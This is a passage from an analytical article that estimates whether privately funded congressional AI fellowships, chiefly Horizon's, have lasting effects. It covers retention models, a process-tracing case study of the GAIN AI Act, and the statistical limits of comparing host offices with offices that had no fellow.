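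Suppose 30 fellows finish every year, half of them convert (c = 0.5), and 80 percent of those already in government stay each year (r = 0.8). The programs then add 15 people a year, and the total levels off at 75, when 15 people also leave each year. If the programs then close, the 75 become 60 after one year, 48 after two and about 25 after five. A single class of 15 fellows, with no class after it, starts with seven or eight converts and has about four left three years later.

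Small changes in r matter a great deal:

| Share who stay each year (r) | Staff level with steady funding | Left five years after funding ends | Left from one class of 15 after three years | Share of the steady level from the three latest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 8 | 2 to 3 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 4 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 150 | 89 | 5 to 6 | 27% |

Changing c scales every headcount but does not affect how fast people leave. Two findings suggest 0.5 is too high. TechCongress has seen 27 percent of its fellows become congressional staff, though that leaves out those who went to agencies. The Harvard study of other fellowships found a 30-percentage-point gap between fellows and finalists, which is a better guide to what the money added, since some fellows would have entered government anyway. With c = 0.3, the number of staff settles at 45, then falls to about 15 five years after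 the funding ends.

Applying the same formula to Horizon's approximate class sizes (15 fellows in 2022 and about 22 a year after that), with one-year terms, c = 0.5 and r = 0.8, gives an estimate of about 30 former fellows in government in 2026. About 11 of them, roughly a third, would come from the first two classes and so be a result of the 2023 surge, while the rest would be a result of later spending. The estimate excludes the 35 fellows of 2026 because Horizon still pays them.

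In reality, r probably varies. CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce within months in 2025, so r there was probably below 0.7 that year. But people who have stayed in government for several years may be less likely to leave than new arrivals, in which case the formula underestimates how many remain after a decade.

The formula also leaves out whether offices refill a post when a specialist leaves. If offices replaced half of the departing specialists with other specialists, r would in effect rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The staff level would double to 150, and 89 people instead of 25 would remain five years after the funding ended. Getting offices to keep the post after the first person leaves therefore matters about as much for a lasting effect as doubling the number of fellows.

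### Whether Congress could hire the experts itself

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded technology fellowships are broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself." Cost is a weak reason not to hire specialists, since Congress could pay 35 of them at Horizon's 2027 rates for the same $5.1 million a year.

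Committee staff would be the closest replacement for fellows, since they also write bills and prepare hearings. A House member's own office can have at most eighteen permanent staff, a cap that does not apply to committees. A fellow with outside pay is not a House employee and does not count toward the cap, but a fellow who joins the permanent staff does. A House member may therefore be glad to host a fellow but unable to keep one, which would hold down c in those offices whatever their budgets.

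The Government Accountability Office's science and technology team is already permanent and about three times the size of Horizon's 2026 class. Kosar concedes that such offices will not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but he thinks they can still employ people who know much more than the average legislator. The GAO team assesses technology, but a congressional office still needs someone who can turn an assessment into a bill.

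A revived Office of Technology Assessment would cost more. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who, with Kosar, argued for a revival in 2018, now puts the cost of an equivalent at closer to $100 million, more than twice the old office's last budget after inflation. He says it would also have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than in the 1990s.

None of these options solves the problem of pay. Britain dealt with it by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits. Horizon's rapid response salaries suggest what experienced people expect to earn in Washington. A fellow used to $200,000 may well have to take a pay cut to move to a government job. By contrast, Kumar Garg, a former White House official, told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that he was earning about $40,000 as a fellow before he moved to a government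 salary. In 2023 Zwetsloot worried about attracting people who would refuse government pay, and Horizon's higher salaries make attracting them more likely.

Supporters of fellowships can reply that hiring is difficult even for an office with money. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government lacks "access to talent and independent expertise." A legislative director with no technical background cannot easily judge a machine-learning researcher, and the researcher may not know whether the work will suit them. A free trial year reduces the risk for both. This is a good argument for trial years, but it does not explain why private donors should pay for them. The government has since started its own version with public money, the US Tech Force, which planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists (Euronews, 2025). Those jobs are also temporary, with terms of one to two years.

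Free help could also let Congress put off hiring its own specialists. Senator Rounds's office had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow in 2023, and in 2026 it has a TechCongress fellow whose subjects include AI. Unless the Senate payroll shows that the office has also hired a specialist, it appears to be relying on one free fellow after another. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also still uses fellows, but it is known to have hired one. It hosted a TechCongress fellow in 2023, hired one in 2025 and has another in 2026.

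Government funding does not guarantee that an office will survive, either. The AAAS congressional fellowships have continued for three decades since the Office of Technology Assessment closed. An office is harder to close than a fellowship or a single post if it has many staff and Congress depends on its work, so the Government Accountability Office's team is more likely to last than a new agency.

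### Whether advocacy would be a better use of the money

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk think donors should have spent more on persuading Congress. One of them, Jason Green-Lowe, was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws. In 2025 he announced that the group would close unless it found new funding within 30 days, and it later shut down. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), one of a series of posts on LessWrong, he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed.

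Green-Lowe argues that AI companies have an incentive to release dangerous models early, because they gain the profit and market share while other people bear most of the harm. He thinks researchers already understand this problem well enough, and that solving it takes political effort. He would require developers to involve at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before they release a billion-dollar model. He also argues against waiting for more research, because little time is left.

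His main target was research, not congressional fellowships. His count left out government employees and groups that mainly recruit people into the field, so it excluded both fellows on a senator's staff and Horizon's own employees. It may have included fellows at think tanks, since he counted people with that title as researchers. But his reasoning also applies to fellowships. If members of Congress lack the will to act rather than the knowledge, a better-informed aide will not change much. The slow buildup of staff also counts against fellowships. In the illustrative model, with 30 fellows finishing a year and r = 0.8, a new program reaches only about 37 of its eventual 75 staff by the third year.

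The best reply is that a donor may not know which law would help. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, and by 2023 he was only tentatively in favor of some policies. Such a donor could reasonably pay for people who understand the technology and leave the decisions to the offices they join. Green-Lowe answers that this caution no longer makes sense, because almost any of the rules he has in mind would be better than none. That is plausible for his more modest examples, such as auditing or whistleblower protection. It is less convincing for licensing, because people who agree about the danger still disagree about whether licensing would protect the leading companies from competition.

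In another reply, a reader argued that many Republicans opposed the advocates' proposals simply because the advocates had taken them to the Biden administration. Green-Lowe partly agreed. He said advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, but added that the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. Fellowships are less likely to provoke partisan opposition because fellows work for whichever office takes them. TechCongress's 2026 fellows have eight Democratic hosts and six Republican ones, as well as the House Appropriations Committee.

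Another reader thought donors should pay for both kinds of work, since people who are good at AI research are seldom good at political persuasion. He had misread the post as an attack on technical research, and he withdrew the objection when Green-Lowe corrected him. His point about skills still applies to fellowships, because Horizon selects scientists and engineers who can learn to write memos and take direction from an office, and many of them would make poor lobbyists.

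A law stays in force after the advocates' grant runs out, whereas former fellows leave government a few at a time. But most bills fail, and an advocacy group whose bills fail may leave very little behind. Green-Lowe warned that closing his group would damage its relationships with Congress. He described its strategy as mainly preparing legislation for a crisis. Those drafts can still be useful after the group has closed, but only if someone in Congress remembers and understands them. A former fellow on a committee's staff would be well placed to do that.

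Programs have begun to combine the two approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which started in September 2026, pays part-time fellows a $5,000 stipend to take their own policy ideas to decision-makers and build support for them. Unlike fellows in a senator's office, they are openly advocates, so the public knows what they want.

Open Philanthropy, which paid for the first Horizon fellows, also funded advocacy, though not Green-Lowe's group. It made large grants to both the charity and the lobbying arm of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Tristan Williams argued in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that donors in the effective altruism movement gave too little to advocacy, but his own list of advocacy groups, which *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* quotes, included Americans for Responsible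 Innovation.

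## Testing whether a fellow shaped a bill

A fellow who left Washington after a year could still have a lasting effect through a clause in a law. Testing for that effect involves one person and one text, so there is no large group to average over, as there is when counting careers. Political scientists use process tracing for questions like this. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes the method as a search for diagnostic evidence. A researcher works out what each rival explanation predicts, then looks for facts that only one of them predicts.

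The GAIN AI Act is the best bill to test, because the Washington Examiner linked it to a Horizon placement. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in 2025. It would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

### What would count as evidence

To have shaped a bill, a fellow must have been in the office while it was writing the bill and must have worked on the bill's subject. Collier calls this kind of check a hoop test, because an explanation that fails it is ruled out. If the fellow arrived after the office had finished the text, for example, the claim fails. A fellow who passes both checks had the opportunity to shape the bill, but so did most of the office's legislative staff.

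Other facts would be strong proof that the fellow shaped the bill, but they might not exist even if the fellow did. Collier calls these smoking-gun evidence. The best example would be a dated draft by the fellow with a clause that appears in no earlier text. A senator publicly crediting the fellow with that clause would be nearly as strong, as would a specific account from the aide who supervised the work. Evidence that proves one explanation and eliminates all the others would be stronger still, but BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have any.

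That a senator hosted a fellow and later sponsored a related bill is weak evidence, since offices choose fellows who suit their existing plans. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how weak:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the fellow mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher starts with a 20 percent probability that a fellow shaped a certain bill. If the fellow shaped it, the office is certain to have hosted a fellow and then sponsored a bill. If not, the same sequence might still occur 80 percent of the time. The sequence is 1.25 times as likely if the fellow shaped the bill, so observing it raises the probability only to 24 percent.

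A draft in the fellow's name would change the estimate much more. If researchers could find one for 30 percent of the fellows who shaped a bill and 1 percent of those who did not, finding one would multiply the odds by 30 and raise the probability from 20 to 88 percent. A thorough search that found nothing would lower it only to 15 percent, because researchers would find no draft for most of the influential fellows.

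In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted that rival explanations need not exclude each other. For example, a senator can be determined to restrict chip sales and still need a fellow to work out how. Asking which clause the bill would have lacked without the fellow is therefore more useful than asking whether the fellow or the senator was responsible for the bill.

### What the GAIN AI Act would have done

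The bill's full name was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required companies applying to sell advanced AI chips abroad to give American buyers a right of first refusal, with 15 days to decide, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that exporters would also have had to certify that their shipments would not create backlogs for American customers or reduce production capacity for them. Exporters also could not have offered foreign buyers better prices than American buyers.

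Supporters argued that chips were scarce. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that Nvidia had more customers than its manufacturer could supply, so every chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a buyer elsewhere. Microsoft supported the bill, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. CSIS also published *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, which objected that the bill would cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits.

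The bill's scope changed, or at least became clearer, during 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* interpreted the first text as covering sales to allies such as Britain as well as to China. In a statement reprinted that September, Banks denied that the bill would restrict exports to allies (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). In October he changed the text so that it applied to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. He said the changes did not alter the bill's intent and had "made it stronger in a lot of ways" (Bloomberg Government, *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). Anyone claiming that a fellow shaped the bill would need to specify which version the fellow worked on.

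### Where the idea came from

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the central argument for the bill months before Banks introduced it. On April 15, 2025, she wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. She complained that Nvidia was selling to Chinese companies "at the expense of U.S. startups and small businesses" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She cited Sam Altman's complaint that OpenAI could not get enough chips, and a backlog for Nvidia's newest processor that would last until the end of the year. Banks did not sign the letter. When his amendment reached the Senate, Warren defended it in much the same terms, saying that small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants.

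Warren's letter contains the argument for the GAIN AI Act but not its method, which is to give American buyers first refusal. She wanted the Commerce Department to act against the H20 directly instead. If Banks's fellow contributed something original, it was more likely the method than the argument.

The Examiner's chronology relied on letters that Banks's and Warren's offices drafted together while Banks's office was hosting the fellow. In one, dated May 28, the senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's planned research center in Shanghai. The letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) covers leaks of chip designs, Chinese pressure to share technology, and the training of engineers who might later work for Chinese rivals, but it does not mention American customers waiting for chips. In July, before Huang traveled to China, senators asked him not to meet companies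 that worked with the Chinese military (*Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The letters show that the two offices were already working together on Nvidia, but they contain little that resembles the bill.

Banks also had his own reasons to sponsor the chip bill, and could easily have done so without a Horizon fellow. *National Review*, in an article his office reprinted, called him one of the leading China hawks in Congress and noted that he had introduced several bills against Chinese Communist Party influence. He also sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

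The first-refusal rule may also have come from advocacy groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation sent its letter in September, after the text had become public, so the letter is evidence that the group supported the bill, not that it helped write it. But Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first funder, had also given the group large grants. If advocates supplied the rule, Open Philanthropy's money might have influenced the bill without the fellowship having any effect. So even if the bill suited Open Philanthropy, that does not show that the fellow shaped it.

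Nvidia campaigned against the bill partly by attributing it to "AI doomers," people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, while Banks defended it as an "America First" policy. Both descriptions were useful in the fight over the bill, but neither is evidence of who drafted it.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence that the fellow had the opportunity to shape the bill is incomplete. The Examiner's account implies that the fellow was in Banks's office at some point in the spring or summer of 2025, but does not show that the fellow was still there when the office wrote the bill. The article does not give the fellow's specialty. Horizon also places biosecurity specialists, who would be much less likely to have worked on a chip bill.

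No one has published a draft, a credit or an account from inside the office. Banks's staff did not answer the Examiner's question about the fellow's role, but this is very weak evidence either way. They would have had reason not to advertise it if the fellow had written the bill, and they might have ignored a critical reporter even if the fellow had done nothing. The available facts are consistent with a fellow who designed the first-refusal rule and with one who never saw it, so they barely change the probability that the fellow shaped the bill.

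Even if the fellow's influence were proven, it would be weak evidence about the 2023 placements. Banks entered the Senate in January 2025, and Horizon terms last at most two years, so his fellow probably came from the 2024 class or a later one.

The bill did not become law in 2025. Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, put it in a package of amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The provision stayed in, and the Senate passed the defense bill on October 9 by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no matching provision.

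In early November a bipartisan group of senators introduced the GAIN AI Act as a separate bill, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, so the Examiner's date of August must refer to the earlier version. Negotiators from the two chambers then left the act out of the final defense bill, which President Trump signed on December 18. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a massive lobbying win for Nvidia.

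Part of the idea may have survived. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Senator Jim Banks' office claimed that a January 2026 Commerce Department rule on exports of the H200, another Nvidia chip, had adopted the GAIN AI Act's core principles. By July 2026, Banks had secured a place in the Senate's new defense bill for his next chip bill, which would also require certification that exports do not undermine American supply. The fellow influenced the H200 rule only if the fellow contributed one of those principles and the Commerce Department took it from the bill. There is no public evidence for the first condition, and Banks has an obvious interest in claiming the second.

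### Three offices in 2023

Unlike Banks's office, three Senate hosts of Horizon fellows answered Politico's questions in October 2023, though to different degrees. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office said the least about its fellow. The fellow, who came from OpenAI, was there while Blumenthal was developing the licensing plan he had announced with Senator Josh Hawley. A spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, only that Blumenthal made his own policy decisions.

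However, the idea of licensing had reached the Senate in other ways. Altman recommended it in May 2023 at a hearing of a Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, and Jeff Alstott of RAND says he shared a licensing proposal with congressional staff a month earlier. Both events came before the Blumenthal–Hawley plan and possibly before the fellow arrived. OpenAI's views were already available to the senator in public testimony, although the fellow's previous job makes the suspicion easy to believe.

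A Senate Commerce Committee aide was more specific, saying that the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. But the dates rule out much influence on the law's text. President Biden signed the act on August 9, 2022, after more than a year of negotiation in Congress, and the fellow almost certainly started that summer, with the first class that Open Philanthropy funded. The fellow could have helped the committee oversee how agencies spent the money, and any lasting effect is more likely to be in that oversight than in the statute.

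Senator Todd Young's office said that its Horizon fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy and was focused on Young's work on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. If that is accurate, the fellow fails the subject test for Young's AI bills. The office had a reason to play down the fellow's role because a reporter was asking about outside influence, but its account fits the fellow's training. The commission's recommendations are a better place to look for this fellow's influence.

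Young's office has also hosted a fellow from another program, TechCongress. *Meet Evan DiPetrillo* announced that DiPetrillo would work in the office on AI and national security. Someone who knew only about the Horizon fellow could credit the wrong person and the wrong donor for an AI idea in one of Young's bills.

### What became of the licensing framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023 as a short outline, not a bill. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop advanced AI, along with legal liability for harm, export controls and disclosure rules. Congress never enacted it. An outline contains few of the definitions and thresholds that a technical specialist would help write, so even a complete set of drafts might show little about the fellow's influence.

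In September 2025, the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. The bill keeps the framework's central idea, that the government should examine powerful systems before release, but replaces the license with a test. A fellow who joined Blumenthal's office in 2023 would have reached the two-year limit by then, and could have influenced the later bill only by staying on the staff or through work that colleagues still used.

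The senators' partnership is better evidence of continuity than anything known about the fellow. Both senators were still in office two years later and still wanted federal control over the most advanced AI systems. Their own views would explain the 2023 outline and the 2025 bill equally well, whereas explaining the bill by the fellow's influence requires an additional step.

### Fellows who worked on export controls

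Horizon itself has connected two fellows to export controls. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon's profile of one, who was at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, credited her with "supporting export controls." The other, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, had researched whether such controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. The committee handles export control laws in the House, and the bureau writes and enforces the rules. The Banks case lacks a similar statement from the program that the fellow worked on the subject.

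Neither description identifies a bill, rule or memo that the fellow changed. "Supporting" is also ambiguous, since it could mean helping with the work or arguing for stricter controls. The Georgetown McCourt School biography of Zeena Nisar, a former technology policy fellow at the same committee, describes her as having supported policymaking on export controls, international security and China. There the word means helping with the work. The Horizon profile may well use it in the same way, and Nisar may be the fellow it describes, although her biography does not mention Horizon.

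A researcher also cannot assume that a Horizon fellow wants tighter controls. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are skeptical. This account is secondhand, based on social conversations with fellows, but some fellows have also published essays against heavy regulation.

Fellows disagree about policy, which makes it harder to infer their influence from a bill's general direction. A fellow's own writing from before the placement is better evidence. If a fellow had published an unusual proposal, such as a 15-day window for domestic buyers, and the same proposal later appeared in the host's bill, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. If a fellow in Banks's office had argued against export controls, that would count slightly against the idea that they inspired the GAIN AI Act.

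Programs can also make more specific claims about credit. TechCongress links one former fellow, B Cavello, to work on algorithmic accountability in Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021, and another, Lacey Strahm, to work on national data privacy at the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022. TechCongress has an interest in its alumni's success, but these claims include enough detail to check. Wyden introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, before Cavello arrived, so the idea cannot have been Cavello's. But Wyden introduced a new version in February 2022, and a researcher could compare the two texts and ask his staff about each change.

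### Records a researcher can obtain

Researchers should start with records that could rule out a fellow's influence, because they are often public and easy to check. In the Banks case, one Senate form on outside pay could show whether the fellow was still in the office in August 2025.

| Record | Where to look | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' reports of outside pay | Senate Office of Public Records | When a Senate fellowship began and ended, and which organization paid |
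| Payroll data | House quarterly and Senate twice-yearly spending reports | Whether and when the office hired the fellow |
| Personal financial disclosures | House and Senate public disclosure offices | Shares or other interests, if the fellow earned enough to have to file |
| Program biographies | Program websites, including archived copies | The fellow's host, subject and previous employer |
| Acknowledgements | *Congressional Record*, press releases, the fellow's later résumé | Whether anyone credited the fellow with a particular bill |
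| Successive drafts | Congress.gov for introduced texts and amendments, staff for earlier versions | When each clause first appeared |
| Interviews | The fellow, the supervising aide, the partner office, advocates | Who proposed a particular clause |

The *Congressional Record*, the official account of debates, is especially useful for the Senate. Senators often ask permission for a named fellow to be on the floor during a debate, and the *Record* includes these requests with their dates. Those entries show that the fellow was working for the senator at the time, and sometimes which bill the fellow was working on. Senators also thank departing fellows in floor speeches, occasionally for specific work.

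Drafts are the hardest records to get. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, and the files in a senator's personal office belong to the senator, who may give them to an archive years later or not at all. The act does apply to federal agencies. If Banks's staff sent the Commerce Department a draft for comment, a request to the department might produce the draft and the senders' names, although the department could withhold some of the material. A similar request could cover the work of the fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

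Interviews can fill the gap if the questions are narrow. A fellow looking for the next job has a reason to exaggerate their role, and an office may deny it so that its senator gets the credit. Answers to whether the fellow "shaped the bill" will mostly reflect those incentives. It is better to ask who first suggested the 15-day window, who wrote it down, and whether an email from that week survives. For the GAIN AI Act, Warren's staff would be good to ask first, because they worked with Banks's office throughout and have little stake in whether his fellow gets the credit.

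## Comparing offices that hosted fellows with offices that did not

Drafts and witnesses can show whether a fellow shaped one bill. To find out whether fellows usually make a difference, a researcher has to compare many offices, some with fellows and some without. The comparison could reveal an effect even if no one can trace any clause to a particular fellow. But few offices hosted fellows, and those that did were unusual before the fellows arrived.

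### How to set up the comparison

The researcher should choose the outcome before looking at any results. Bills about frontier AI are the easiest to count, but the category needs a definition, such as bills that put duties on the developers of the most capable models or fund government testing of them. Amendments to larger bills could count if they meet the same definition. Hearing questions are more common, so they could reveal a smaller effect, but only members of the relevant committees can ask them. The researcher could also look for text that a bill shares with a think tank's published proposal.

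A researcher who tries all four measures and reports only the strongest result will often find an effect that isn't there. If fellows had no influence, and each measure independently had a 5 percent chance of showing an effect anyway, at least one of the four would show an effect about 19 percent of the time.

When a bill shares text with a proposal, only unusual wording should count as evidence of a fellow's influence, because bills are full of stock legal phrases. The proposal must also be older than the bill. Even then, a lobbyist could have passed on the wording as easily as a fellow. In *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues combined the coding of bills with a survey of 80 congressional staff, and cautioned that coding may have to vary with the subject of the bills. Rules that work for health bills may therefore not work for AI bills.

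Each host office should then be compared with offices in the same chamber and party that have similar seniority, committee seats and earlier records on AI. The best candidates may be offices that offered a fellow a place and were turned down. Horizon claims that most of its fellows get several offers, so most placements should leave at least one such office. These offices would serve as the comparison group, as the finalists did in the Harvard study of careers. The match would still be imperfect, because fellows probably prefer offices where more is happening on AI.

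Finally, the researcher applies the Harvard study's difference-in-differences method to the outcome before, during and after the fellowship. In an invented example, host offices introduce two frontier AI bills per ten offices in the year before the fellows arrive, eight while they are there and four in the year after. Comparison offices introduce two, five and four. The fellows therefore added three bills per ten offices while they were present and none afterward.

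### Whether ordinary staff change what members do

Political scientists have studied aides who move between offices, because a move helps separate the aide's influence from the member's. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) used employment records for 1997 to 2010 to link two representatives if the same senior aide, such as a chief of staff, had worked for both within about six years. They asked whether linked representatives were more alike than their seniority, party status and committee posts would predict.

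Linked representatives were slightly more alike in legislative effectiveness, a score based on how many bills representatives introduce, how important the bills are and how far they get. The average score is about 1. For each extra point one representative scored, a linked representative scored about 0.04 points higher than expected. When Montgomery and Nyhan also counted links through policy aides, linked representatives voted slightly more alike too.

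Offices that share staff might resemble each other because similar offices hire the same people. To check this, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at pairs of representatives who would share a senior aide only in a later Congress. If the aide caused the resemblance, these pairs should not yet have resembled each other. The estimate for them was 0.027, compared with 0.043 for pairs already linked. The 0.027 was not reliably different from zero, but its margin of error also included 0.043, so similar hiring may explain part of the result. Montgomery and Nyhan also tried to link offices through aides who specialized in the same issue, but found only a handful of links per Congress even for the most common specialties, and specialists in frontier AI would be rarer.

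Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, measured the contribution of individual aides more directly. They treated an office's output as a sum:

Bills in a quarter = each aide's contribution + the office's own contribution + the effect of that quarter on all offices + chance

No public record lists which aide wrote which bill, so Kao and Ji inferred aides' contributions from their moves between offices. They credited an aide when output fell at the office the aide left and rose at the office the aide joined. They measured output by counting the bills a representative backed from the day of introduction. Their data came from House payroll records for 2016 to 2022, which covered about 15,000 personal staff, roughly 2,800 of whom changed offices.

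Staff accounted for about 40 percent of the gap between offices that produced many bills and offices that produced few, with estimates ranging from 37 to 49 percent depending on the method. For bills that got out of committee or passed the House, the staff share was only 20 to 25 percent. Output changed in the same quarter that an aide arrived, and Kao and Ji found no sign that it had been moving that way before.

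They also looked at the office the aide had left, which matters more for whether fellowships have lasting effects. Starting in the quarter the aide left, they could not distinguish the aide's effect on that office from zero. They concluded that aides influence legislation through the work they do while present, not by changing the office's structure or culture.

This is the best available guide to what happens when a fellow leaves, but it is indirect. Kao and Ji counted bills, so they would have missed an office that wrote better bills but no more of them. They left out the Senate and all committees, where many fellows work. Fellows paid by outside sources do not appear in the payroll data.

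One of their findings suggests that technical aides may have more room for influence than other staff. Representatives accounted for most of the left-right differences between offices' bills, but staff accounted for about 80 percent of the differences on less partisan issues. AI was one of those issues in 2023, when Blumenthal worked across party lines with Hawley, and Heinrich did the same with Rounds and Young.

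However, experience in Congress seems to matter, and fellows usually have little. Kao and Ji cite research finding that experienced staff helped new members and committee chairs, but not the average member. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites McCrain's finding that offices with more combined staff experience tend to be more effective.

There is little research on science fellows themselves. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarizes a study in which researchers surveyed 68 science and engineering fellows and interviewed congressional staff between 2017 and 2019. They wanted to know whether offices use science to form positions or to defend ones they already hold. They did not compare the bills of offices with and without fellows.

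The strongest design tried in Congress is a randomized trial, reported in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021). It randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to receive help from a program that connects them with researchers or to receive none. According to the researchers' own account in Issues in Science and Technology, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, the offices with help were no more likely to introduce bills on children and families, the subject of the trial, but their bills used more of the language of research and evidence. A count of bills would have missed this effect. The program supplied contacts rather than a full-time aide, so a fellow's effect could be larger.

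### Why fifteen placements are too few

The Washington Examiner counted fifteen Horizon placements in Congress. Suppose that each was in a different office and, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of all offices sponsor a frontier AI bill. If fellows made no difference, an average of 1.5 of the fifteen host offices would sponsor one. The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly *k* of them do:

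Probability of *k* = (number of ways to choose *k* offices from 15) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(15 − *k*)

Chance alone would lead four or more host offices to sponsor a bill 5.6 percent of the time. A result of four, nearly three times the average, would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5 percent standard. Five would meet it, because chance produces five or more only 1.3 percent of the time.

Real effects would often go unnoticed under that standard:

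| True share of host offices that sponsor a bill | Average number out of 15 | Probability of seeing five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (fellows have no effect) | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 3 | 16% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 48% |
| 40% | 6 | 78% |

Even if a program doubled the rate of sponsorship, the effect would go undetected about five times in six. A researcher would need about 70 host offices to detect a doubling 80 percent of the time, and more if they also had to estimate the normal rate from a small comparison group.

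The useful number is also lower than fifteen, because the Examiner's count includes the fellow in Senator Banks's office, who probably came from a class after 2023, and may include biosecurity specialists and committee placements. Committees do not sponsor bills, so a researcher would have to judge them by their hearings, reports and amendments. One of the 2026 TechCongress fellows helps the House Appropriations Committee track its proceedings more efficiently, which a count of AI bills would not include.

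Pooling Horizon's placements with those of TechCongress and AAAS would enlarge the sample, but many fellows in those programs work on privacy, energy or health, so including them would dilute any effect on frontier AI.

### Offices that were already interested in AI

More data would not fix the bias in which offices get fellows. The four senators Politico named as Horizon hosts in 2023 were all among the six who led Schumer's forums or the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. If Horizon had chosen four of the hundred Senate offices at random, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 260,000.

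The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the fellows may not have caused it. Part of the first Heinrich fellow's job in 2022 was to support the Senate AI Caucus, which shows that the senator was already interested in AI. Older programs also tend to place fellows in offices that are already interested. Fellows sponsored by the American Geophysical Union interview with congressional offices and accept an offer, so only offices that want a fellow get one. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson said in a statement published by the American Institute of Physics that many colleagues had "repeatedly sought AAAS fellows."

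Suppose that an office keen enough to seek an AI fellow had a 30 percent chance of sponsoring a frontier AI bill anyway. Even if the fellows had no effect, there would be about a 70 percent chance that four or more of the fifteen host offices sponsored one. A researcher who compared these offices with the average office would mistake this for a large effect of the fellowships.

Researchers can rarely compare congressional offices that gained or lost staff with offices that did not, because staffing changes usually apply to a whole chamber at once. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes an exception. In 1995 the House abolished legislative service organizations, groups of members that had their own staff, so the members who led them lost staff support while other members did not. No one has made a similar cut to AI fellowships. Horizon could make a fair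 comparison possible by choosing at random which interested offices it introduces to fellows, but it would have to override some fellows' preferences, and the sample would still be small.

### Comparison offices that also get help

The comparison can also make fellows look less influential than they are. A former fellow who takes a job in a comparison office brings the same skills there, which narrows the gap between the two groups. By December 2025, 35 TechCongress fellows had become congressional staff, so this would happen often enough to matter. Researchers should leave any office that has employed a former fellow out of the comparison group.

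An office without a Horizon fellow may have a fellow from another program. In 2026 a TechCongress fellow is working on AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, and another is working on AI and national security for Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri, so neither office would be a sound comparison for an office that hosted a Horizon fellow.

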